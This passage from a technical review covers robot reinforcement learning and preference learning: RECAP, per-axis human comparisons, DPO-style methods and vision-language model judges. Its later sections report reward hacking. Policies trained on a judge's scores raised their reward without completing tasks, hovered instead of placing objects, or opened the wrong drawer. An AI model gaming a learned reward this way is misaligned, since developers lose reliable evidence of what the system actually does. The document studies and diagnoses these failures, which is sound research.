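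The other method was a version of PPO that used an approximate probability for each movement. It trained stably only when the researchers kept its updates very small, and it barely improved on supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that RECAP suits a fixed collection of old runs, but the comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO works best when it can collect fresh attempts after every few updates. Chen and colleagues used PPO successfully with the same family of models in a simulator, where it can do this. The comparison also covers only one task, and the researchers who designed RECAP tuned the alternatives themselves.

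In the 2026 version, Amin and colleagues also trained a policy without the robot's unaided runs, and it did worse on T-shirts and shorts. They conclude that a mixture of unaided runs and corrections is usually best. But their 2025 description of the data lists no corrections for this task. If that was still true in 2026, the weaker policy learned only from demonstrations, and the test shows that unaided runs help but not how they compare with corrections.

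Retraining the whole model is expensive, and other researchers have tried to train less of it. Amin and colleagues mention several approaches:

- **Add a correction.** A small network adjusts each movement that the VLA proposes. If the VLA moves the gripper 3 cm, for example, the network may learn to subtract 0.4 cm.
- **Train only the action head.** The backbone stays as it was.
- **Choose among proposals.** The VLA suggests several movements and a value function picks the best.
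- **Choose the starting noise.** In the earlier example of an obstacle, noise that starts on the right leads the robot past it on the right, so a network that picks the noise also picks the side.

These methods need less computation, but choosing among proposals or starting points can't produce a movement the VLA would never make. Adding a small correction can produce new movements, but only ones close to the original. Some researchers then train the VLA to imitate the improved behaviour, so that the VLA keeps what the smaller network learned.

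### Removing one unwanted behaviour

The team also tested whether RECAP could remove a specific mistake. A robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table. The fine-tuned policy often left the collar facing down from that starting position. Raters counted a run as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up.

After two rounds of 600 runs each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly, without anyone writing a formula for the position of a collar. Only the raters' definition of success changed, and the value function learned to recognise the movements that led to it. A developer could use the same procedure for other habits that a person can see at the end of a run.

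The robot needed a lot of practice to handle one shirt in one starting position. At up to 200 seconds each, 1,200 runs take as much as 67 hours of robot time. It is also unclear whether practice alone produced the improvement. Amin and colleagues say the robot learned without corrections, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 runs with corrections for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 without.

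Corrections can change a robot's behaviour with far less data. Springenberg describes a robot that pressed down so hard on coffee grounds that it nearly lifted itself off the table. The people who recorded the demonstrations had pressed hard to make sure the grounds were flat, and the robot had learned to do the same. After 30 to 50 runs with human corrections, it pressed much more gently. This is an anecdote without measurements, but it suggests that when a person can show the right behaviour directly, the robot doesn't need hundreds of attempts to find it.

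### What speed and success leave out

RECAP's reward contains only the time taken and a yes-or-no label at the end, so training can make any other aspect of the robot's behavior worse to save time. For example, the reward did not penalize the robot for pressing too hard if it still made a good espresso within 200 seconds, although the people who watched it objected to the force.

Suppose a robot can set a cup down gently in three seconds or bang it down in one without spilling. Both runs count as successes. With a limit of 200 seconds, the two seconds saved are worth 0.01 on the value scale, so the gentle movement is more likely to get a negative mark. Pausing while someone reaches across the table is also more likely to get a negative mark, unless the value function has learned that not pausing leads to failure.

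The single label also hides differences in quality. Raters judged each run on several criteria, such as how neat the fold was and where the robot placed the shirt, and the team combined these judgments into one label. A shirt that barely passes therefore gets the same credit as a perfect one, or more credit if the robot folded it faster.

Even the balance between speed and reliability may not be what an owner wants. A robot that takes 120 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has 27 successes an hour, while one that takes 90 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time has 32. The reward can also favour the faster robot. If a failure counts as −1 and the limit is 200 seconds, the slower robot has an expected return of −0.64 and the faster one −0.56. That may be acceptable for cardboard boxes, but someone whose robot carries hot coffee would probably prefer the slower one because it fails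 half as often per attempt.

Developers can include more in the definition of success, as the collar experiment did, or correct the behaviour directly. They can also ask people to compare runs on each of several qualities, which preserves information that a single label loses.

### A reproduction in simulation

RLinf's *RECAP*, a guide to an open-source version of the method built by outside developers, applies it to π0.5 on one of LIBERO's long tasks. The developers trained a starting policy on a few demonstrations, keeping it weak so that the improvement would be visible, and collected 4,096 runs with it. One round of RECAP raised its success rate from 48.8% to 66.5%.

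This supports the central idea that a policy can improve by learning from its own marked successes and failures. It doesn't test the claims about real robots, and the data included no human corrections. Unlike the original method, RLinf's version by default leaves bad actions unmarked instead of marking them as negative, and the policy then uses only what it learned from the positive examples. This makes RLinf's version closer to imitating the best 30% of actions.

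The improvement is modest for a simulated task. SimpleVLA-RL made much larger gains on LIBERO's long tasks, although it used a different model and collected new attempts throughout training. There is less reason to rely on a fixed set of old attempts when a simulator can generate unlimited new ones. RECAP's advantage is on tasks without a good simulator.

### Where robots should practise

Researchers disagree about how many tasks fall into that category. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, which learned first by imitating text and then by reinforcement learning in artificial environments. He considers it untenable for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task until the robot is reliable. He is highly confident that the winning approach will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which developers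 recreate real situations in a conventional simulator, train the policy there and return it to the robot.

Hausman and Springenberg prefer real experience to simulation, which they use only as a research tool. They did all of the reinforcement learning for π\*0.6 on physical robots. Springenberg's main example comes from the chocolate factory, where a new shipment of flattened boxes had poor perforations. The sheets stuck together, and the robot sometimes put two on the table at once. A programmer would probably have simulated separate sheets, so the policy would never have practised pulling them apart. On the real robot, the problem appeared in the data, and the policy learned to put the extra sheet back.

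Hausman adds that simulation has worked much better for walking than for handling objects. A walking robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body, which developers build only once, whereas a robot that handles objects needs to know how each of them will react. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* makes a similar distinction between walking and hammering. The floor stays still, but a hammer twists and slips in the hand. A policy can learn a hammering technique that works only because the simulated friction is slightly wrong.

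The experiments with simulated practice partly support Hausman. Reinforcement learning taught FetchMan's humanoid when to stop walking but hardly improved its grasping. It did make Shi and colleagues' arm much better at opening a real drawer. Simulated practice can therefore improve how a robot handles at least some objects, especially when the policy also trains on real demonstrations.

A simulator also doesn't always have to be very accurate. arg min's *Reticulating Splines*, a post based on a graduate course in control, describes an autonomous driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more detailed one. According to the post, no one knows in general how accurate a simulation needs to be, and engineers have to find out by trying. This weakens the argument that developers must model every object in detail, but it also means Vedder can't be sure in advance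 which tasks his approach will cover.

The sticking boxes don't show that real-world training is necessary either. Once a robot has encountered the problem, an engineer could add it to a simulator, which is the first step of Vedder's approach. Someone would have to model how damp or badly cut cardboard sticks and tears, and the next shipment might fail in another way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time and labor real-world training takes. Two rounds of box assembly took 1,920 runs of up to ten minutes each, or up to 320 hours of robot time, with people present to label, reset and intervene.

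Hausman expects this price to fall below zero, because a robot that does paid work collects data while it earns money. That applies only once the robot is good enough for someone to pay for its work, and only to tasks where its mistakes do little harm. He says that tasks where failure would be catastrophic, and homes, which raise privacy and safety concerns, may not be the best places to start. In those settings a simulator has an advantage regardless of cost, because a simulated robot's mistakes don't injure anyone.

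## Human preferences about how a robot does its task

RECAP's reward doesn't measure how gently or neatly a robot works, though a person watching can judge both. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collect such judgements from people who compare two videos of a robot arm. Annotators name the qualities that matter for the task, such as speed, care or neatness, and pick the better run on each. The researchers call each quality an axis.

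### Why overall votes can cancel out

Suppose a robot serves soup twice. Run A takes 30 seconds and spills some, while run B takes 60 seconds and spills nothing. If ten people choose the run they prefer overall and split five to five, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their votes best when both runs have the same score. A reward model trained on these votes learns nothing about speed or spilling.

If the same people vote on speed, nine might choose A and one might click B by mistake. On cleanliness, nine might choose B. A's best-fitting score is then 2.2 points higher than B's on speed and 2.2 points lower on cleanliness.

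An uneven overall vote can be worse than a tie. If seven of the ten annotators prefer A, the model learns that A is 0.85 points better, and a policy trained on that score learns to hurry and spill. The result depends mainly on how many annotators happened to care more about speed.

Torne and colleagues had a robot move toast from a tray to a plate, and annotators found it hard to say which runs were better overall. In one run, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use the spatula but drop the toast.

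### One reward model for all the axes

The annotator watches two complete runs side by side and marks the better one on each axis, or marks them as equal, in which case training ignores that label. The reward model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives images from a run and a question that asks for the score on one axis. For each pair of runs, the loss is

loss = sum over the named axes l of −log σ(r(better run on l | l) − r(worse run on l | l))

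The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the axis as an extra input. Because the axis is text, the model can learn from "speed", "fast" and "efficient" together, whereas separate reward models would treat them as unrelated. Different pairs can also have different numbers of axes.

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues scored each moment separately. Here, the score at each moment depends on all the images up to that point, because a single image can't show whether a movement was jerky. The run's total score is the sum of these scores.

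In one table-setting run, the scores from a model trained on separate axes changed as the robot put down each item. The scores from a model trained on overall votes spiked near the end, when the robot was not completing anything important. This is only one example, but it suggests that separate axes help the model identify the important moments in a task.

### Asking the policy for high scores

The policy is a version of π0.5. The reward model scores every recorded run on a chosen set of axes, and a program rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. It then adds them to the instruction as text. A quick run in which the robot touched the toast might carry the words "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". The policy learns to reproduce the run's actions given these scores:

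loss = −sum over time steps of log π(action | observation, axis 1: score 1, …, axis K: score K)

(π0.5 uses flow matching, so its training replaces the log probability with the flow-matching loss.)

This resembles RECAP, except that all the actions in a run share one score per axis, whereas RECAP gives each action a single mark. A user can ask for a slow, very clean run by changing the scores, without retraining. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new runs and comparisons.

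### Results on six tasks

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a physical arm and two in simulation.

| Task | Demonstrations | Robot's own runs | Pairs compared | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put toast on a plate | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 |
| Set a table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 3 |
| Sort two objects (simulated) | 300 | – | 70 | 5 |
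| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 200 | – | 100 | 2 |

The toast comparisons produced 1,477 labels, or about five per pair. Each label took a little over half as long to collect as an overall vote, because the annotator watched the videos only once for all the axes. But five labels took about 2.7 times as long as one overall vote on the same pair.

The researchers therefore also trained a policy on overall votes with roughly as many labels as their own method. For the shorts, collecting that many votes would have been too expensive, so they instead allowed somewhat more annotation time than their own method used. The table gives average success rates on the physical arm, with about 20 trials per method and task.

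| Task | Cloning demonstrations | Cloning demonstrations and successful runs | Overall votes | Votes by axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

Votes by axis beat the next best method by 38 percentage points. The cube task inflates this lead somewhat. It tests whether the robot uses the bowl that the scores specify, and the other policies apparently had no input specifying the bowl, so they could only guess among the three bowls. Without this task, the lead is still large, at 33 points. The toast result contributes most to that lead, while the difference on the shorts could partly be chance.

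In simulation, the axes mattered less for sorting objects. The policy trained on them succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 79% for the one trained on overall votes, a difference within the margin of error. A simplified version of RECAP, trained on success and time, succeeded in only 17%. But this version judged progress over a single step instead of 50 and used no human corrections, so its result is weak evidence about RECAP itself.

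How the policy used the scores mattered much more. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the same axes and weighted imitation by the average, success on the sorting task fell to 18%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the policy the scores as input, even when there is only one score.

### New combinations and steering

The peg task tested whether a policy can combine qualities that never appeared together in the demonstrations, which included fast and slow runs to the left peg but only slow runs to the right peg. When the researchers asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy succeeded every time and took 253 time steps on average. The policy trained on overall votes took 392, and the cloned policy took 348.

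They then set the same policy to use the left peg, and it again succeeded every time, in 242 steps. Torne and colleagues write that the other policies can't be steered this way, but their detailed results only partly support this. The policies trained on overall votes also reached the left peg in 96% to 97% of trials, though they took over 370 steps. They had probably learned to associate a low overall score with the left peg. The real advantage of having two scores is that a user can specify the left peg and high speed separately, which isn't possible with one.

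The simulated policies received exact object positions, and their reward model had a fixed set of outputs, one for each axis, instead of taking the axis's name as input. The test therefore supports scoring each axis separately but doesn't show that a robot can combine qualities described in words.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Freeform Preference Learning trains a reward model first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models, skips that step. It starts from the same goal as InstructGPT's training, which is a high reward minus a KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the best possible policy under this goal:

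π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier mug example, the reward for the side grasp was 0.4 higher than the reward for the grasp from above, and β was 0.2. The formula multiplies the odds of the side grasp by e^(0.4/0.2), or 7.4, which raises its probability from 40% to 83%.

DPO uses the formula in reverse. A policy that has moved from 40% to 83% is acting as if the side grasp were worth 0.4 points more, so its probabilities already contain a reward:

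r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(better) / π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse) / π_ref(worse)])

If people prefer the side grasp in 60% of comparisons, this loss is lowest when the policy uses that grasp about 83% of the time. Training needs only recorded comparisons and ordinary supervised updates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that the method performs as well as or better than existing PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning. The paper does not settle how well the resulting policy performs in situations unlike its training data.

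*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO from single answers to whole robot runs. The log probability of a run is the sum of the log probabilities of its actions, so the same loss applies if the two runs being compared start from the same state. Like GRPO, the method treats all the actions in a run alike, including any good ones in the worse run.

The rankings don't come from people. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks important points in the image, such as a handle. A language model then writes a formula for the cost of each stage, for example one that penalises passing close to an obstacle. A run's final score combines three parts:

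- the costs of all the stages
- how probable the policy itself considered the run
- whether the run succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues pair the highest-scoring runs with the lowest-scoring ones, train the policy on these pairs, and repeat with new runs. A developer chooses the goal, such as safety, but a model determines what that goal means in each scene. The second part of the score also favours what the policy already tends to do, which may not be what people prefer.

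In 300 trials over 30 tasks on a physical robot, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO on individual steps and 32.3% for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the cost functions written by the language model lowered GRAPE's average success rate in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%, but no one asked people whether they preferred the behaviour these functions produced.

### Learning from the moment a person steps in

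DPO on single actions needs a good and a bad action for the same observation. A language model can answer one prompt twice, but a robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try a different movement. When a person takes over, the correction starts from the situation the mistake created. Someone could rebuild the earlier scene by hand, but the cup, camera and arm would rarely end up in exactly the same positions.

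Action Preference Optimization (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*) therefore doesn't use pairs. As in human-gated DAgger, a person takes over when the robot gets into difficulty. A program labels the last ten actions before the takeover as bad and all other actions, including the person's corrections, as good. The physical robot acted 20 times a second, so ten actions took half a second.

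The loss adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for language models that learns from single answers marked good or bad. For each action, it calculates how much more likely the action has become since the start of the training round:

r = log[π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)]

Training then maximises

- λ_good × σ(r − z) for a good action
- λ_bad × σ(z − r) for a bad action

where z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Suppose the starting policy gave a bad action a probability of 20%. With z at zero, lowering that to 10% raises the sigmoid term from 0.50 to 0.67. Further reductions add less and less, so training has little reason to push any one action to extremes.

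The weights λ account for the distance between actions, which the usual token loss ignores. If the right movement is bin 120, a prediction of bin 121 is almost perfect, but a prediction of bin 200 may cause a collision. Xia and colleagues convert the tokens back into movements and measure how far the policy's prediction is from each good or bad action. Good actions get more weight when the prediction is far from them, and bad actions get more weight when it is close, because the policy is then about to repeat the mistake.

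The researchers started from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations for the simulated tasks and 100 for a physical task of fitting a square piece over a stick. They then collected 50 runs with interventions for each simulated task and 20 for the physical one. The altered scenes had a new position, background or colour.

| Method | Simulation, four tasks | Physical robot, usual scene | Physical robot, altered scenes |
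|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 65% | 20% |
| Cloning with corrections | 39.0% | 65% | 15% |
| DPO with artificial mistakes | 37.0% | – | – |
| GRAPE's loss | 41.5% | 75% | 35% |
| KTO | 44.5% | – | – |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% | 85% | 47% |

(The paper prints 43.5% for KTO, but its four task results average 44.5%.)

The improvement over the starting policy in altered scenes is convincing, with 28 successes in 60 trials compared with 12. The lead over GRAPE's loss is less certain. In simulation, most of the lead over KTO comes from a single coffee-making task, so the evidence for the new weights is weaker than the evidence for learning from interventions. The DPO result is weak evidence about real pairs, because the researchers made the bad actions by adding random noise to the policy's own movements.

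The ten-action rule is crude because it counts the original mistake as good if the person reacts a second late, and harmless actions as bad if the person steps in early to be safe. Interventions can in principle teach a robot how people want a task done as well as how to complete it, since an owner might take over just because the robot is moving too fast near a glass. But the label doesn't include the reason for the intervention, and the experiments measured only success.

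### When axes conflict

In GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues examined the effects of optimising one quality at a time. They trained three versions of the policy with different cost settings and tested them on a physical robot.

| Training goal | Collision rate | Average number of steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| Safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| Efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |
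| Task completion | 39% | 132 | 58% |

The efficient version was the fastest but collided more often than the policy it started from. The safe version collided least but was the slowest. In simulation, however, the efficient version collided less than the starting policy, though still more than the safe version, so increasing speed doesn't always reduce safety. Changing the balance between speed and safety requires training another policy.

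In *MO-VLA*, Yang, Wu and Jing (2026) train a single policy that can follow any balance between two objectives. Programmers write both rewards in advance. One, called efficiency, is for finishing quickly, and the other, called safety, is for smooth movements that use little energy. A language model turns a word in the instruction into weights, so "carefully" might mean 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. During reinforcement learning, the policy practises with many weights and maximises the weighted sum of the two rewards.

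On eight simulated tasks, the method averaged 90% success, compared with 64% for behavioural cloning and 88% for reinforcement learning with a single reward. On a drawer-opening task, changing the instruction from "rapidly" to "precisely" shifted the behaviour steadily from efficient to smooth. At each extreme, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained for that objective alone.

The method needs no human labels, but it can't learn a quality that nobody has programmed. Its safety reward function would reward an arm for smoothly pushing a glass off the table. Freeform Preference Learning could add "don't push things off the table" as an axis, but this would require new comparisons and further training.

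Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. Suppose a robot can work in three ways, scored for speed and care: hurried (10, 0), painstaking (0, 10) and moderate (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the moderate way always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the moderate way, even if the owner wants it. Alternating between the extremes averages 5 on both, but half of the runs are still careless. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit of fixed weights as a serious problem when training language models on conflicting objectives.

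Users can ask a policy conditioned on separate scores directly for 4 and 4, but they can also ask for a combination it can't achieve. If five axes were independent, only one run in 100,000 would be in the top tenth on all of them, and the toast task had 276 runs. Real axes are often related, which makes such runs less rare, but a request for top scores on every axis may still describe a run unlike any in the data. The peg experiment shows that the policy can sometimes produce such a run. When it can't, training doesn't determine which quality it will sacrifice. Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of suitable scores to future work.

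For some qualities, no trade-off is acceptable. An owner may accept a few wrinkles in exchange for faster folding but refuse any added risk of injury, however much time it saves. Torne and colleagues mention an alternative from other researchers that improves one main objective while keeping the others above a minimum.

### Whose preferences the robot learns

Separate axes resolve disagreements about what matters more, but people can still disagree about what an axis means. Almost everyone will agree on which of two runs was faster, but they may not agree on which was more formal. In the table-setting task, the researchers defined the most formal layout as the one with the small plate to the left of the large one. Someone with different table manners would label the same runs the opposite way, and the votes on "formality" would cancel out just as overall votes do.

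Three authors handled the real-world experiments, including collecting preferences, and the paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed. Its results therefore show that a robot can learn a consistent set of preferences, but not how it would perform with a varied group of users.

Other experiments suggest that this is hard. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried several methods on crowd-sourced labels for simulated robots. None fitted the labels well, and choosing informative pairs worked no better than choosing pairs at random. The paper suggests that the labels may have mixed several different preferences. *PrefMoE* (2026) notes that annotators can give opposite answers about the same pair of runs, and that one person's answers can change over time. It trains several reward outputs and a network that determines how to combine them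 for each run.

More varied outputs help only if people really do disagree. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how well robots adapt to individual people, checks this by asking the same person the same question again. If Anna always wants the robot to knock and Ben never does, they have different preferences, but if Anna changes her answer each time, the difference between them may just be noise.

A robot can then learn about its own user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method called VPL that infers a short list of numbers from each person's comparisons and gives it to the reward model as an extra input. This suits a robot with one owner better than a robot in a shared kitchen, where somebody still has to decide whose wishes come first. Averaging people's preferences makes that decision implicitly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point about language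 models, where the way developers combine conflicting answers determines which interpretations the system still learns from.

### Qualities that nobody names

The toast task is the only one in which annotators clearly chose their own axes. They wrote 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics, including plating quality, hygiene and speed. The paper says the researchers set the axes in advance for the other three physical tasks, but elsewhere it describes the annotators for the shorts-folding task as writing their own. As the folding improved, those annotators' labels shifted from whether each fold had happened to wrinkles and alignment.

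This shift is useful because people often notice a quality only once the robot's larger mistakes are gone. But people may never label some of their preferences. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* (2026), which studies how robots handle cloth, describes preferences as often subtle, personal and hard to put into words. Its method adapts the robot with a few demonstrations, so a person can show how they prefer cloth to be folded without having to describe it.

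The reward model scores only named qualities, so the policy also copies whatever usually accompanied them. If the robot scraped the plate loudly in its fastest runs and nobody listed noise as a quality, a robot asked for speed will also scrape the plate.

An overall vote can capture a person's dislike of a run even when they can't explain it, so developers could ask for one alongside the named axes. If annotators keep preferring runs that score no better on any named axis, they are probably reacting to something missing from the list.

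## Vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour

Torne and colleagues needed a person to watch every pair of videos, and RECAP needed a person to label every run. A vision-language model can do this work instead. Given camera images and the instruction, it returns a verdict that training can use as a reward, as Gemini did for SIMA 2. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for physical robots and compared policies trained on its scores with policies trained on a person's labels.

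### What to ask a judge for

A success detector classifies a robot's attempt as a success or a failure, and its typical error is to report success too early. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) found that general models often reported success in pick-and-place tasks when the robot had only picked the object up. A yes-or-no result also gives the robot no credit for partial progress.

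A progress score gives partial credit, such as 3 out of 5 for dropping a toy beside the towel it belongs on. This helps a weak policy learn, but a robot that carries the wrong toy to the towel may also get a high score.

A preference judge compares two attempts. RL-VLM-F (2024) prompts a vision-language model to choose which of two images better fits the task. It then trains a reward model on the answers, so the vision-language model replaces the human contractors who compared attempts for Christiano and colleagues. A comparison doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded. If both images show failures, the judge may still favour the one that looks better.

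In Eureka (2023), a language model writes the reward as code instead of judging images. A policy is trained on that reward in simulation, and the language model revises the code based on the results. The code can use exact object positions, so it avoids visual mistakes, but a badly chosen formula still rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Making failures out of successes

A judge needs failures in its training data, but robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues took their demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and turned many of them into failures in two ways.

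One way is to keep the video and change the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A small Qwen model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4. If the video shows the robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, it gets partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf and none for an instruction to clean the pot. The Playhouse team swapped requests in a similar way, but didn't use graded scores.

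The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, for example while the pepper is still in the air. GPT-5 mini checks the examples from both methods and discards those whose score doesn't fit.

Lee and colleagues added runs from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results, so the dataset includes real failures. The full dataset has 54,135 examples. They used 45,072 of these to fine-tune two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each version takes a video and an instruction and gives a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

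The five-point score was chosen after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. A continuous progress score had no clear advantage over the five-point score.

### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos. For some of these models, the table gives the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average.

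| Judge | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These figures probably overstate agreement with people. For most videos, one person saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, then accepted or rejected the score. The test excluded rejected examples. This procedure may also favour GPT-5 mini, because it had helped to make the labels.

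The evidence that training on artificial failures helps judges recognise real ones is weak. Leaving out the artificial failures raised the error over all datasets from 0.85 to 1.45, but most of the failures in those tests came from the same process as the training failures. RoboArena is a better test because people scored its runs. There, a 4B model trained without artificial failures had an error of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the full version. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so the artificial failures may still help with others.

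Accuracy also varies greatly between robots. On videos of a two-armed robot handling towels, RoboReward 8B had an average error of 1.39.

### Policies trained on the scores

The judges then provided rewards for training a physical arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the starting noise of an existing diffusion policy. For comparison, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The table shows success rates in 20 trials per task.

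| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. Human labels improved it more, but only by five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be chance.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model, made mistakes that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed drawer run, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

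In simulation, more accurate judges generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on recorded videos as a useful guide to how well a judge will work in training. But a judge with high average accuracy can still make the errors that matter most.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its runs, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 runs:

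- 50 are successes, of which the judge accepts 45
- 950 are failures, of which the judge accepts 95.

Only 45 of the 140 rewarded runs, or 32%, are real successes. If the robot succeeded half the time, 90% of the same judge's rewards would be correct. A judge's rewards are therefore least trustworthy early in training, when successes are rare. For 90% of its rewards to be correct at a 5% success rate, the judge could accept only about one failure in 200.

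A judge that judges 900 of the 1,000 runs correctly can still lead training astray, because its mistakes usually follow a pattern. Suppose all 95 accepted failures are runs in which the robot holds the monkey above the towel. Hovering then always earns the reward, while putting the monkey down earns it 90% of the time. Hovering is also about twice as common at the start, so training is likely to favour it. If the mistakes were random, a success would earn an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1, so training could still work, though slowly.

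### Higher scores without success

Gumbsch and colleagues observed this kind of reward hacking when they trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers as the only reward. Over five training runs, the average reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

Demo2Reward rewrites the judge's instructions before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests them on clips from a few demonstrations, weighting the rejection of failures 100 times as heavily as the acceptance of successes. On a can-moving task, the best wording lowered the share of failures that the judge accepted from 26.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of successes accepted from 100% to 68.8%.

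For a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, these rates would raise the share of correct rewards from 17% to 100%. The 100% figure is optimistic, because the "failures" in the clips were unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, and a robot's own failures are more varied. Still, the new wordings led to better policies on the simulated tasks. When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, the resulting policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined success check.

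The best wording was sometimes inaccurate. For example, it could describe a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the model interpreted the image. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which a judge scores the same run differently when the instruction is paraphrased.

*Wan-R1* (2026) reports reward hacking in a model that generates videos of maze solutions, with no robot involved. After training on another model's verdicts, the video model produced videos in which the character followed a convincing but wrong path.

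### Opening the wrong drawer

Reward hacking is harder to notice when the policy also improves at the real task. *Robometer* (2026) found that RoboReward often gave high scores to robots doing the wrong task. The paper's new judge, also called Robometer, had 18 true positives and no false positives in one reinforcement learning test. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then found a similar error in Robometer.

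Luo and colleagues gave a simulated arm the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained copies of one policy on different rewards and used the simulator to check which drawer each copy opened. The last row of the table shows a remedy they tried.

| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% |
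| Simulator's own check | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% |
| Robometer on edited images | 31% | 16% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had worked. Wrong-drawer failures also rose on a physical arm, from 8% to 24% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's check.

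Robometer's overall accuracy also didn't show how poorly it distinguished successes from failures involving the wrong drawer. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise.

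Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because the formula behind DPO multiplies the probability of each run by e^(score/β), which favours outcomes that score above average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every run received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

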